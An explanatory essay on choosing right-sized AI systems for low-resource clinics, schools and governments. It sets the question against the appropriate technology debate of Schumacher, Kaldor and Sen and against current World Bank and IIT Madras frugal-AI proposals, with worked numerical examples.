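# Right-sized AI for low-resource institutions and the appropriate technology debate

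## What appropriate technology meant, and what a right-sized AI system is

Appropriate technology is technology chosen or designed to suit its users' money, skills, materials and needs. The idea took shape in the 1960s among economists who worked on aid to poor countries. Donors at the time favoured large modern plants and machinery, although recipient countries often had little capital, few engineers and small markets. Supporters of appropriate technology wanted cheaper and simpler equipment. Their opponents replied that poor countries should have the best equipment available.

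There is now a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI). *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), a World Bank policy brief, promotes "small AI", meaning practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems where infrastructure and skills are limited. The Bank points out that 2.2 billion people remain offline and low-income countries account for less than one percent of ChatGPT use. Critics of such advice fear that it will leave poor people with second-rate tools.

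### Schumacher and intermediate technology

Ernst Friedrich Schumacher (1911–1977) was a German-born economist who spent some twenty years at Britain's National Coal Board. In 1955 he took three months' leave to assess Burma's development plan for the United Nations. *E. F. Schumacher and the Making of “Buddhist Economics,” 1950–1973* (Leonard, 2019) treats the visit as the turning point of his career. His official report had little effect in Rangoon. He also wrote a private essay, "Economics in a Buddhist Country", which warned Burma against copying Western development and circulated more widely than the report. Jaya Prakash Narayan, an Indian socialist who had become a follower of Gandhi, published the essay in a 1959 book, and Schumacher soon had an audience in India.

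The STEPS Centre's *Concept of ‘Intermediate Technology’ introduced* dates the idea of intermediate technology to a report Schumacher wrote in 1962 for the Indian Planning Commission, which drew up the national economic plans. India had many workers and little capital. Intermediate technology, his original term, means tools more productive than traditional ones and far cheaper than modern industrial ones. A donkey plough is an example, since it does more work than a hand hoe and costs a small fraction as much as a tractor.

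Schumacher put the case to British readers in the *Observer* newspaper in 1965, and in 1966 he and some associates founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group. The charity, renamed Practical Action in 2005, recounts this history in *E.F. Schumacher’s founding philosophy and how it still guides us today* (2021). Critics heard "intermediate" as "inferior", so at a conference in 1968 the Group settled on "appropriate" instead.

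One of the Group's early successes was in Zambia, where egg producers wanted cheap cartons made from waste paper. The smallest machine on the market had to make a million cartons a month to cover its costs, but Zambia needed only about a million a year. According to Real Life's *Appropriate Measures*, a magazine essay on the movement, the Group started from the quantity Zambia needed and designed a much smaller machine that made cartons at a reasonable price and could produce more as demand grew.

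Schumacher's *Small Is Beautiful*, a collection of essays and lectures, came out in 1973 and became a best seller. Development agencies took up solar cookers and refrigerators that need no electricity, and by the early 1980s more than 1,000 organisations worked on the principles of appropriate technology. The movement's branch in rich countries focused more on energy and the environment. California opened an Office of Appropriate Technology in 1976, and around the same time a national centre opened in Butte, Montana, to find energy savings for low-income communities.

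The movement then faded, though people who followed it disagree about when and why. Real Life attributes the decline to Schumacher's death in 1977, the stigma of low-cost tools and the market-minded politics of the 1980s. The political theorist Langdon Winner dated the end to 4 November 1980, when Ronald Reagan won the US presidency, a claim that a reviewer in The New Atlantis called ludicrous. *The Death of Appropriate Technology I* (Polak, 2010) puts the end at about 2000. Paul Polak's organisation had sold more than 2.5 million foot-operated irrigation pumps at about $25 each, and he believed that a tool nobody will buy is not worth making.

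### What "right-sized" means

A right-sized AI system is the least demanding AI system that meets a stated requirement with a tested margin of safety. Its demands are the money, electricity, connectivity, data and trained staff time it needs from the institution that uses it. The requirement has to be stated, in words or numbers, before anyone picks a system.

Suppose a clinic wants to screen patients for tuberculosis and requires a tool that flags at least 85 of every 100 patients who have the disease, among its own patients and on the phones its nurses carry. A tool that flags 90 of every 100 in a test under those conditions scores five points above the requirement. But if the test included only 50 sick patients, the result could easily be off by eight points in either direction, and the tool might fall short. With 500 sick patients, the uncertainty shrinks to under three points.

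The definition does not mention model size, so if only a very large model meets the requirement, that model is right-sized. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 edition of the World Bank's World Development Report, similarly recommends matching the model to the risk, with a much higher standard for disease screening than for everyday tasks.

### Four meanings of "small"

In discussions of AI, "small" can mean four different things, and a tool can be small in one sense and very large in the others.

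When engineers call a model small, they usually mean it has few parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, may have hundreds of billions of them. The World Bank sorts models into three sizes, using rounded parameter counts.

| Parameters | Memory needed | Where the model can run | Connection needed |
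|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 billion | 2–20 gigabytes | Phone or laptop | None |
| 10–100 billion | 20–200 gigabytes | Single server | Local network, no internet |
| More than 100 billion | More than 200 gigabytes | Data centre | Constant internet |

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so ten billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes of memory. The smallest class therefore includes both two-gigabyte models that fit on a modest smartphone and 20-gigabyte models that need a good laptop. Language models in this class are called small language models. A model of the middle size needs a server but no internet, so a district hospital or a town hall could run one on its own network. UlizaLlama, a Swahili language model, is small in this sense. It runs on its own server and answers text messages from new and expectant mothers as part of a Kenyan service called PROMPTS.

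A tool can also be small because it does only one thing. Nuru, a phone application for farmers, identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves and works offline. Models of this kind usually have few parameters too, but having few parameters doesn't limit a model to one task. A language model with three billion parameters is considered small, yet it will still respond to requests for a poem, a translation or a diagnosis. A single-task model is easier to test because it takes one kind of input and picks from a short list of answers.

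In other cases only the user's device is simple, and it connects to a large model running elsewhere. Ask Viamo Anything, a telephone service run by the social enterprise Viamo, works this way in Zambia, where smartphones made up only about half of mobile connections in 2024. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) describes a typical call. A farmer dials 667 on a basic phone and asks aloud how to protect maize from pests. Software turns the question into text and sends it to ChatGPT, and another program turns the reply into speech. The farmer hears the answer an average of three seconds after asking and can then ask another question. Subscribers of the mobile operator MTN get ten free calls a month. Callers do not need internet access or the ability to read.

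About 36,000 people asked the service roughly 614,000 questions between May 2023 and January 2025, and 95 percent of the questions received a response. Pilot users made an average of 25 calls in the 20 weeks after the launch, up from five in the 20 weeks before. Viamo had chosen callers who already used its platform often, so these figures are weak evidence of how readily the general public would adopt it. They also don't measure whether the answers were correct or helped anyone, and Deshpande lists measuring impact among the remaining tasks.

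The phone is almost the only small part of this system. The telephone network, the speech software and ChatGPT all have to work at the same time, and each question costs Viamo money. The Zambian pilot worked only in English, the first language of about two percent of Zambians. Viamo has since started pilots in French in the Democratic Republic of Congo and in Urdu in Pakistan, and its *Voice AI at population scale* advertises calls in the user's own language.

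Lastly, an operator may deliberately limit what a capable system is allowed to do, as Viamo does with the same service. It discards questions on violence, hatred and other sensitive subjects, and it has adopted tools that confine answers to material from its partners, such as international development organisations. Its other AI product, Ask An Expert, is limited to a particular sector. ChatGPT could answer the discarded questions if Viamo did not filter them out. Such limits can fail, whereas a leaf classifier cannot answer questions about violence at all. Deshpande notes that callers, including young ones, may still encounter unsafe content.

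### How developers make small models

A capable team with the right data and modest computing power can build a single-task model. A small model that handles many tasks is much harder to build, and developers usually adapt one from a larger or an existing model. They have three main methods, which they often combine.

Distillation means training a small model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the "teacher". The developer gives the teacher many questions or texts and records what it produces. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the record can include these probabilities as well as the word itself. The developer then adjusts the student's parameters until its probabilities come close to the teacher's. A common measure of the gap is the sum, over all possible words, of p × log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a word and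 q is the student's. The probabilities carry more information than the word alone. If the teacher gives "malaria" 60 percent and "typhoid" 30 percent as the next word in a case note, the student learns that the two illnesses are easy to confuse. The student also picks up the teacher's mistakes. Because it has fewer parameters, it cannot hold everything the teacher holds, so it does best on the kinds of question the developer thought to ask.

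Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data, for example a few thousand patient questions with good answers. The model stays the same size and gets better at the intended job, though it sometimes gets worse at others. UlizaLlama started out as Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, which means that Meta has published its parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. A common shortcut in fine-tuning is to leave the original parameters unchanged and train a much smaller set of new ones. For a block of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, which contains 16 million numbers, the new set can be two strips of 4,000 by 8, which contain only 64,000. The computer multiplies the strips together to get a correction of the same shape as the block. This makes fine-tuning feasible for a university department or a small company.

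Quantisation saves memory by rounding a model's parameters to lower numerical precision. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, but about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits, which may fit on a phone. Four bits can only distinguish 16 values, so the software splits the parameters into small groups and stores a scale for each group, which it uses to approximate the original numbers. The loss of quality is usually slight at eight bits and modest at four, and it grows quickly below that. The loss may also be uneven across languages, so a developer who checks the rounded model only in English can miss damage in other languages.

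### Less capable in general, good enough at the task

Capability rankings average over a very large number of tasks, most of which a given clinic or school will never need. A smaller model can rank far lower and still do one job as well as the leader, or better. The World Bank gives the example of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, where a small, fine-tuned model beat a far bigger one at flagging offending posts. The small model probably did better because it had learned from Nigerian posts, with their local slang and mixture of languages, while the big one had learned mostly from English written elsewhere. Some tasks, such as sorting benefits claims, also require only a certain amount of ability, and more adds little.

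The Nigerian result dates from 2024, and general models have improved a great deal since, so the same comparison might turn out differently today. The task was also labelling, which is the kind of work that suits a small model best. The World Bank concedes that small models lag most on complex or open-ended work. A nurse's question about what to do next for a patient with five complaints is work of that kind.

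Small models have also improved quickly. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 one with 3.8 billion had reached that level. By the World Bank's size classes, a capability that needed a data centre in 2022 could run on a phone two years later. Frontier models have since become far more capable than the first ChatGPT, but an institution whose needs it met still has the same needs. The institution can now meet them with a much smaller model, so a system that was right-sized two years ago may be too big today.

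### What makes an institution low-resource

A low-resource institution is a clinic, school, court, local government or small organisation with a serious shortage of money, trained staff, electricity, connectivity or data. Institutions differ a good deal in which of these they lack.

According to the World Bank, 32 percent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity as of 2024, and 68 percent had no consistent internet access. Even a capable chatbot is of little use in such a school if it needs a constant connection. A model that runs offline on a teacher's phone is more likely to be useful, if the teacher has a suitable phone and somewhere to charge it.

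A small rural hospital in the United States has different shortages. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, classes some as critical access hospitals, which have no more than 25 inpatient beds and are generally more than 35 miles by road from the next hospital. A hospital like this has steady electricity and usually a workable internet connection. But it may have no radiologist on site at night and only one or two people to maintain its computers, and it has few patients to share the cost of keeping an emergency room open. Running a small model on its own server would remove the need for an internet connection that is mostly reliable, but would give its technicians another machine to maintain. A commercial cloud service may well be less demanding for the hospital, even though it runs a model many times larger.

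### Three positions

People who advise low-resource institutions take three broad positions. Some would choose the simplest system that does the job with the staff, power and money the institution already has. Others would supply the best tools available, because they expect a capable system to do the most good where skilled people are scarcest and do not want poor people to get an inferior version. A third group cares most about local control, and wants institutions to be able to run, repair and change their own systems without depending on one outside supplier or donor.

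## The case for fitting the tool to the institution

People who would fit the tool to the institution argue that a machine or program depends on the people, power, supplies and skills around it to produce results, so a tool designed for a place that has all of these may do badly in a place that lacks them. Schumacher (1973), in *Small is Beautiful*, made this claim part of an economic argument about unemployment in the villages and small towns of poor countries. People who now recommend small AI reason in much the same way.

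### The cost of a workplace

Schumacher rated technologies by the cost of equipment per worker. In his shorthand, the traditional tools of a poor country were a £1 technology and the machinery of a rich country a £1,000 technology, although he put the real average for modern industry at about £2,000. Intermediate technology would cost around £100. He did not think the size of the business mattered much, since a small workshop that needed £2,000 of equipment per worker suited a poor district no better than a large factory that needed the same amount per worker.

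In a talk to the India Development Group in London, E. F. Schumacher estimated how much India could spend on equipment for each new job. National income was about £15 billion a year, and he thought the country would be lucky to set aside five percent of that, or £750 million, to equip new jobs. India needed about five million new jobs a year, which left £150 for each. With a fixed budget, more expensive equipment for each job would mean fewer jobs.

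| Equipment per job | New jobs a year from £750 million |
|---|---|
| £150 | 5,000,000 |
| £1,500 | 500,000 |
| £5,000 | 150,000 |

Schumacher gave the last figure as about 170,000, slightly more than his own numbers produce. He left out growth in national income and population, assuming the two would cancel out.

He also considered how long a worker would need to save for the equipment. In rich countries it cost about one year's earnings, so a worker who saved one month's earnings a year could in principle buy a workplace after 12 years. Where the equipment costs ten years' earnings, saving at the same rate takes 120 years. A technology that expensive cannot spread from one household or workshop to the next as people copy their neighbours.

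Schumacher believed that modern factories with expensive equipment took customers from village producers and destroyed traditional jobs faster than they created new ones. People who lost their work moved to the cities, which could not employ them either. He cited Puerto Rico, where a vigorous industrial programme added about 5,000 factory jobs a year between 1952 and 1962, while the labour force would have grown by about 40,000 a year without emigration.

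From this he drew four conditions for new workplaces. They should be where people already live. They should be cheap enough for a country to create in large numbers without impossible levels of saving and imports. The methods should be simple enough that production, organisation, finance and marketing don't demand much advanced skill. The work should mainly use local materials and supply local customers.

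The division in the table is sound as long as the budget stays fixed, but critics such as the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor held that the most productive equipment would make the economy, and so the budget, grow fastest. Schumacher accepted that only modern industry can make some goods, but he thought the poor rarely needed these urgently and instead needed building materials, clothing, household goods and farm tools. Medical diagnosis fits less easily among those needs.

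Schumacher wanted jobs, while clinics and schools want better services, but the same arithmetic applies to the number of institutions a budget can reach. With $1 million a year, a health ministry could pay for a $20,000 system in 50 clinics or a $1,000 system in 1,000 clinics. Schumacher quoted the economist Gabriel Ardant on this point: "Coverage must come before perfection." The difference in reach is usually smaller for software than for tractors, because copying a program costs almost nothing and most of the expense at each site is for devices, connections and staff time.

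### Equipment that stands idle

Schumacher expected expensive equipment to underperform even in the few places that got it. He wrote that every developing country had industrial estates in rural areas where modern machines stood idle most of the time for lack of raw materials, transport, finance or customers. He thought a modern workplace could be productive only in modern surroundings.

He used this point against Kaldor, who had suggested that ten times as much capital per worker might produce twenty times as much output. If so, a pound spent on modern machinery yields twice as much as a pound spent on simple equipment. But that comparison assumes both run all the time, and output falls in proportion to the time a machine is idle. If the simple equipment runs all the time, the modern machine has to run more than half the time to yield more per pound, and if it runs only one day in four,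 it yields half as much.

More advanced technology generally needs more capital, specialists and planning to support it. Schumacher illustrated this with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's account of the Ford Motor Company. In 1903 Ford started with about $30,000 in cash and 125 employees, and its first car reached the market four months later. Sixty years later, the company needed three and a half years and $59 million to design and tool up for a new model, the Mustang. It had almost £10,000 of assets for every employee, about a hundred times the 1903 figure. It also needed specialists, managers to coordinate them, and plans that reached years ahead. A poor country had trouble finding people who could run a firm like the Ford of 1903, and Schumacher thought it had almost no chance of starting at the level of 1963.

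Economists call the other things a tool needs its complements. For an AI system they include electricity, a connection, data, skilled staff, competent management and workable rules. A program that reads X-rays is of no use to a clinic without an X-ray machine, and of little use to one that cannot treat the patients the program identifies.

### Why the newest tools suit rich countries

According to economic theory, poor countries cannot simply wait until they have the complements and then use the same tools as everyone else, because the direction of technical progress also puts them at a disadvantage in the meantime.

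Acemoglu's *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014) traces this idea to a 1969 article by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. Output per worker can be written as A × f(k), where k is capital per worker, f(k) is the output that this much capital makes possible, and A is technical knowledge. Most economists assumed that an invention raised A by the same proportion at every level of k. Atkinson and Stiglitz thought it more plausible that A depends on k, so that output per worker is A(k) × f(k). An improvement then raises A only for the technique in use and for others close to it. If farmers who each have $100,000 of machinery find a way to grow 20 percent more, A rises by 20 percent at k = $100,000 but doesn't change at k = $500, where farmers work with hand tools.

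In the growth model of Basu and Weil's *Appropriate Technology and Growth* (1996, published in a journal in 1998), countries improve a technique by using it, and the improvement also helps techniques with a similar amount of capital per worker. Suppose a rich country has capital of 100 per worker, a poor one has 20, and improvements made at 100 help every technique down to 90. The poor country can use all the rich country's knowledge for free, but it gains nothing from those improvements until its own capital per worker reaches 90, which takes about 31 years at five percent growth a year. New technology therefore spreads slowly even when nothing blocks it. But in the long run, a country that keeps accumulating capital reaches techniques that others have already improved, and countries with the same policies eventually have the same income per person, whatever they started with.

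Acemoglu objects that rich countries lead in technology mainly because they spend money on research, which a model of learning through use leaves out. In 2001, he and Fabrizio Zilibotti built a model that includes research and looks at differences in skill instead of capital. Inventors in the model can design machines for skilled or unskilled workers. They all live in the rich North and earn money only there, because the poor South does not enforce patents. So they design mostly for skilled workers, who are plentiful in the North. The South can copy every machine for free, but it has few skilled workers to use them.

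In a simplified version of the model, output is (N × H) + (M × L), where H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and N and M measure how good the machines for each group are. Out of every 100 workers, 60 are skilled in the North and 10 in the South. If research aimed at the North gives N = 3 and M = 1, the North produces 3 × 60 + 1 × 40 = 220 and the South produces 3 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 120 with the same machines. If inventors had divided their effort evenly, so that N = M = 2, each would have produced 200. The full model also lets prices adjust, but the South would still be richer relative to the North if inventors aimed at the whole world's mix of skills.

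The outcome depends on who pays inventors. If the South enforced patents, inventors could earn money there and would design more machines for its workers. Trade between North and South can make the mismatch worse, because it changes the prices inventors respond to.

None of these models attributes poor countries' lag to mismatch alone. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, list it beside weak education, poor management, distorted institutions and shortage of credit. In their model, a country with such handicaps grows as fast as the technological leaders in the long run, but at a lower level of income. They also keep the older idea, which supports the other side of the debate, that a country far behind the leaders can improve quickly by copying them. Mismatch reduces this advantage but does not necessarily remove it.

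### Crop pests as a measure of misfit

The models do not show how large the effect is, and it is hard to measure because a country where foreign technology works badly is often poor, with bad roads and weak banks, and any of these could explain its low output. In *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry (2025) measure misfit in agriculture using the pests and diseases that attack each crop, which have little to do with roads or banks.

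*Who Benefits from Technological Progress* points out that productivity differs between countries even more in farming than in manufacturing, and that roughly half of private investment in agricultural research takes place in the United States. Much of this research aims to make crops resistant to particular pests and pathogens, which do not live everywhere. The western corn rootworm does great damage to American maize but is absent from Africa, where other insects, such as the African stalk borer, attack the crop. Resistance to rootworm therefore doesn't help African farmers.

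The measure depends on how much two countries' pests overlap. If ten pests attack maize in each country and nine of them are the same, a maize variety from one should do well in the other. If only two are the same, it probably won't. The overlap also differs between crops, so a country might share most of its wheat pests with the United States but few of its maize pests. Bad roads and weak banks hold back both crops, so if imported maize technology does worse there than imported wheat technology, pests are a more likely explanation.

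Moscona and Sastry combined the ranges of pests and pathogens with data on new plant varieties, patents and farm output. They found that innovation concentrates on the growing conditions of the leading countries. Countries whose conditions differ more from these receive less of the technology, and their farmers produce less. Using a model, they estimate that inappropriate technology explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

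That is a large share for a single cause, though it leaves at least four-fifths to others. The estimate also depends on the assumptions of the model that turns local effects into a worldwide figure. Crops may be close to the best case for the theory, since resistance to the wrong insect is almost worthless, while a chatbot trained mainly on American text may still be of some use to a Kenyan nurse. AI is also quicker to adapt. Breeding a new variety takes years, while fine-tuning a language model can take weeks once someone has collected local questions and answers.

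### Two tools and one specialist

A single institution faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A clinic with a specialist on site only some of the time might have to choose between two diagnostic tools. Tool X yields 100 units of benefit a day when a specialist is there to use it and 40 without one. Tool Y yields 70 with a specialist and 60 without.

If the specialist is present on a fraction s of days, the average benefit of X is 100s + 40(1 − s), or 40 + 60s. For Y it is 70s + 60(1 − s), or 60 + 10s. With a specialist there 20 percent of the time, X averages 52 and Y averages 62. The two are equal when 40 + 60s = 60 + 10s, or s = 0.4, so X is better only if the specialist is present more than 40 percent of the time.

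A developer who tested both tools at a teaching hospital would correctly rank X far ahead there, 100 to 70. At the clinic the ranking reverses, although neither tool has changed. X's worst days are also worse than the other tool's, which matters if a mistake can kill a patient.

The result depends heavily on how well X works without a specialist. If its makers raised that figure from 40 to 55, X would be better on average as long as the specialist was there more than one day in seven. At 60 or above, X would be at least as good as Y every day. Much of the disagreement about AI in poor institutions is about this number, because a capable enough system might do part of the specialist's work. A clinic could also use X when the specialist is in and Y otherwise, for an average of 68, but it would have to maintain both systems and train its staff on them.

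Y is not a weaker version of X. A weaker version would be a third tool, Z, a cheap copy of X that does everything 70 percent as well.

| Tool | With a specialist | Without a specialist | Average, specialist present 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, the leading tool | 100 | 40 | 52 |
| Y, designed for clinics without specialists | 70 | 60 | 62 |
| Z, a cheap copy of X | 70 | 28 | 36.4 |

Y and Z are equally good when a specialist is in the room, but Y is more than twice as good without one because its designers started from the clinic's conditions. The economic theory supports Y, and supports Z only where money is so short that Z is the only option. Developing a seed that resists African pests takes as much science as developing one that resists American pests, and the Zambian egg-carton machine was a new design for a smaller market. In AI, distillation or quantisation alone tends to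 produce something like Z, since it makes a general model cheaper without adapting it to the place where it will be used. Producing Y usually takes local data, tests with the actual users and changes to how staff use the tool.

This distinction also gives a better answer than Schumacher's to the complaint that such advice withholds the best from poor people. He replied that the complaint came from people who could already help themselves, while the really poor had neither the best nor the second best. That is a point about who was complaining, not an answer to the complaint. The complaint is fair when someone gives a clinic Z and calls it appropriate, but not when they give it Y, which is the best of the three tools for that clinic.

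### The World Bank's case for small AI

The World Bank recommends small AI where resources such as electricity and connectivity are scarce, because most development tasks need far less computing power than a frontier model uses. Training a frontier model also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than most developing countries can afford.

The Bank compares a model to an engine and an application to a car. A nurse or a farmer uses the application, and how it reaches them matters as much as the model inside. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, combines scripted lessons with a large model in the cloud and reaches pupils through text messages, at a running cost of about $5 per student. Cough Against TB, which the Indian organisation Wadhwani AI built with the government's tuberculosis division, runs offline on a phone and uses the sound of a cough to identify who needs a confirmatory test.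 This screening helps only if a laboratory can do the test and a clinic can supply the drugs.

The Bank expects the main gain to be that such applications will reach more people, because they work on phones people already own, even with a weak signal or none. A small model also uses much less electricity than a large one. An organisation that runs an open model itself pays no per-use fee and can keep its data in the country.

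The Bank acknowledges that small AI is less capable in general and fails more often when conditions differ from those in its training data. A screening tool for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took because the clinic's lighting differed from the lighting in its training images. Small tools therefore still need to be designed for local conditions. Large general models are trained on more varied data, some of which may help them in a new clinic, while small models depend more on whether their developers collected data in the right place. The Bank therefore wants developers to test a tool where people will use it and to keep monitoring its performance as conditions change.

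The Bank also wants "good enough" to be a starting point that countries improve on. It hopes that running small tools will be a first step for some countries towards developing their own models.

### Fixing the requirement before choosing the model

The Bank's advice leaves open how an institution should decide what is good enough. The Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras has proposed a procedure, which Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) call Responsible Frugal AI and describe as right-sized AI in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*. They complain that buyers seldom write down what the user's task requires. Without a written requirement, an organisation cannot judge how much capability is enough or test whether a tool provides it, so many end up with more capability than the job demands, or with a useful capability that nobody has fitted to a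 job.

The frugal approach starts with the institution's requirement. The institution then asks whether it needs AI at all and, if it does, chooses the smallest model that meets the requirement with a verified margin. Formally, it chooses the option m with the lowest resource use c(m) for which q(m) ≥ r + d, where q(m) is performance, r is the requirement and d is the safety margin. The usual approach is to choose the option with the highest q(m) that the budget allows.

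A town hall that wants to send residents' letters to the right department could apply it as follows. Its clerks route 90 of every 100 letters correctly, so it sets r at 90 and adds a margin of 3 for changes in what people write about. In a trial on its own letters, simple keyword rules get 84 right, a small classifier gets 94 and a frontier model gets 97. The town chooses the classifier because it is the simplest option that reaches 93. It would not have needed AI if the keyword rules had reached 93.

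Ravindran and colleagues distinguish makeshift devices, which people assemble from whatever parts they have, from "advanced" frugal products, which engineers design with current science to meet a fixed need at low cost. They want frugal AI to be the advanced kind. Their framework covers data, computing power, the model and daily operations. Its checklist starts with establishing the need for AI and ends with checking costs and which country's law governs the data before any expansion. It also calls for human oversight of high-stakes decisions and a cap on total resource use, because cheaper AI could lead people to use so much more of it that the savings disappear.

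The weak point is the requirement itself. Setting a minimum works well for routing letters, where a mistake delays a letter by a few days. But in screening for a deadly disease, each additional case found may save a life, and there is no natural level at which finding more stops being worthwhile. A clinic whose current method finds 80 of every 100 sick patients might set its requirement at 85 and choose a model that finds 88, when a larger one would find 97. The procedure gives the right answer only if the requirement takes account of what better tools could achieve, and an institution used to poor tools may set it too low.

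International policy leans the same way as the Madras group. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, appeals to proportionality, the principle that the means should not exceed what the aim requires. Under paragraph 86, as Ravindran and colleagues quote it, states should ensure that those who develop and run AI "favour data, energy, and resource-efficient AI methods". The Recommendation is not binding. Its wording also concerns the total resources a system uses, including those in a distant data centre, while a village clinic cares mostly about what the system requires of the clinic. A large model that answers questions over an ordinary phone call uses a lot of resources overall but requires little of the clinic.

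### Testing and governing a narrow tool

Supporters of fitted tools prefer single-task models partly because they are easy to test. Ravindran and colleagues add that smaller, better-scoped systems are often easier to maintain, interpret and govern.

A narrow model can take far less work to test than a general one. A model that sorts photographs of leaves into three diseases and "healthy" has four possible answers. With 300 photographs of each kind, 1,200 in all, a tester can fill in a 16-cell table that shows how often the model mistakes each condition for each of the others. A general assistant that answers farmers' spoken questions on 20 topics in five languages, for both experienced and first-time callers, has 200 combinations to test. At a hundred questions for each, people who know both farming and the relevant language would have to grade 20,000 answers, and the test would still miss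 any question that nobody thought to include.

Large models may also be harder to evaluate. Ravindran and colleagues review a dispute over whether some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. Some researchers believe they do, and others think the sudden jumps partly reflect how researchers score the tests. If the abilities do appear abruptly, tests on a smaller model cannot always reveal what a larger one can do, so developers need to test again at each increase in size. Ravindran and colleagues think this justifies spending more on evaluation, but they do not think it settles whether larger models are worth building.

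A tool with one job is also easier to manage. The institution can put one person in charge of it, record its errors in a single list and switch it off without losing anything else. A town hall that relies on one general assistant for letters, translation and benefits advice may have to stop all three when the benefits advice goes wrong.

These advantages shrink as the number of tasks grows. A rural nurse may see malaria, a difficult pregnancy, a burn and a child with a cough in one morning. Testing, updating and training staff on a separate tool for each task could take more effort than using one general system. Narrow tools also miss problems they were not built to find, so a cough screener for tuberculosis will not detect heart failure. And a narrow system can be efficient but unfair, as Ravindran and colleagues acknowledge. The case for narrow tools is therefore strongest for frequent,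 well-defined tasks with a clear next step, such as a confirmatory test.

### Who pays for tools that fit

Even where a fitted tool would be the best choice, it may not exist. In Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model, inventors neglect the South because they earn nothing there, and the World Bank sees a similar problem in AI. A tool for poor people may never earn back what it cost to develop, even if it is cheap to run, because its users cannot pay what it is worth to them. For example, the Bank reports that even the largest models do far worse in African languages than in English or French, but adapting a model to one of these languages may not bring in enough money to interest a company. Governments also need tools for internal tasks that have no commercial market.

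The Bank therefore wants governments to make such tools cheaper to build by opening their data and providing access to computing power. India's national AI mission has supplied a domestic developer with the chips to train a model for local languages. Ravindran and colleagues want shared public AI infrastructure, so that agencies do not each have to build their own, and would make frugality the default for AI in the public interest.

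Purchasing rules also affect whether a tool fits the institution. A government that buys whichever model tops an international ranking rewards performance under test conditions, which may be very different from those in its own clinics. The Bank suggests rewarding tools that run offline and keep data in the country.

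## The case for giving poor institutions the best tools available

Opponents of appropriate technology make economic and moral arguments. Some economists argued that simple tools keep poor countries poor, because they leave too little profit to pay for better equipment later. Others, above all the American doctor Paul Farmer, accused experts of recommending for poor people what they would never accept for themselves. People are making both arguments again about AI, now that a farmer with a basic phone can ask a very large model a question.

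### Kaldor and Sen on profit and growth

In a passage quoted in Kevin Carson's *E. F. Schumacher vs. Liberal Technocrats on Third World Development*, Kaldor claimed that a given sum spent on the latest equipment yields far more output than the same sum spent on simpler equipment that needs more workers. Because Kaldor took the amount of capital as fixed, he expected a country to produce less in total if it spread the money over many cheap workplaces.

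The Indian economist Amartya Sen examined a stronger form of the objection in his first book, *Choice of Techniques* (1960), which grew out of articles he wrote while India's government was planning its industries. According to the economic historian Amiya Kumar Bagchi, Sen's rule was that a planner who wants the fastest growth should choose the technique that leaves the largest surplus, which is the value of output minus wages. If workers are so poor that they spend everything they earn, the surplus is all the country has to invest.

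Suppose a planner has one million rupees for equipment, and every worker earns 100 rupees a year.

| | Hand method | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment per worker | 500 rupees | 5,000 rupees |
| Jobs | 2,000 | 200 |
| Output a year | 220,000 rupees | 120,000 rupees |
| Wages | 200,000 rupees | 20,000 rupees |
| Surplus | 20,000 rupees | 100,000 rupees |

Here the hand method yields more output per rupee of capital, so Kaldor's claim is false. The surplus rule still favours the machine. If the owners reinvest all the surplus, capital grows by 10 percent a year with the machine and by 2 percent with the hand method. Machine output overtakes hand output after about eight years. Employment takes about thirty years to catch up, which is a long time for the 1,800 people who would have had jobs under the hand method.

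The conflict disappears if the government can raise investment in some other way, such as choosing the hand method and taxing away 80,000 rupees of the wages. The country would then invest as much as it would with the machine, and 2,000 workers would share 120,000 rupees instead of 200 sharing 20,000. But each of the 2,000 would live on 60 rupees a year, and a weak government may not be able to collect the tax. Bagchi notes that by 1968 Sen traced the whole problem to rates of saving that were too low. Sen had warned in the book that a simple rule of this kind rests on naive assumptions about economic facts and social values.

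Sen applied his thinking to the Ambar Charkha, an improved hand-spinning wheel that Indian officials promoted from the mid-1950s. A spinner could make six to eight hanks of yarn on it in an eight-hour day, compared with one or two on a traditional wheel. This made it close to what Schumacher later called intermediate technology. Officials expected a person who spun 300 days a year to earn at least 240 rupees, or 0.8 rupees a day. The government also paid about a quarter of the price of hand-made cloth to help it sell.

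In Bagchi's account, Sen used the spinning wheel to show that planners should follow market prices where overriding them would cost the budget or society too much. If a spinner earns 0.8 rupees a day but adds only 0.6 rupees to the value of the cotton, someone has to cover the remaining 0.2 rupees, or 60 rupees a year for each wheel. For 100,000 wheels, the subsidy is six million rupees a year, and every extra wheel leaves less to invest.

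Gandhi had already met the same difficulty in the 1930s, when he pressed the national spinners' association to raise its wages. The price of hand-spun cloth rose, sales fell and textile mills sold more imitations. The India Forum's *Lessons of Khadi from a Century Ago* gives this history in a defence of hand-spinning. Gandhi recommended spinning only as a supplementary income, which was worth having for a family with no other work in the dry season. That income could not pay for the next generation of equipment, and Gandhi did not claim that it would.

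### Schumacher's replies, and a test of them

Schumacher denied that the amount of capital was fixed. An unemployed man produces nothing, he wrote, while even a poorly equipped man produces something, and part of what he makes can be capital. This argument is strongest where people use their spare time to build things they need, such as a well or a grain store. It is weaker where a government pays wages, because the new workers will spend the money on food and clothes that others have to supply.

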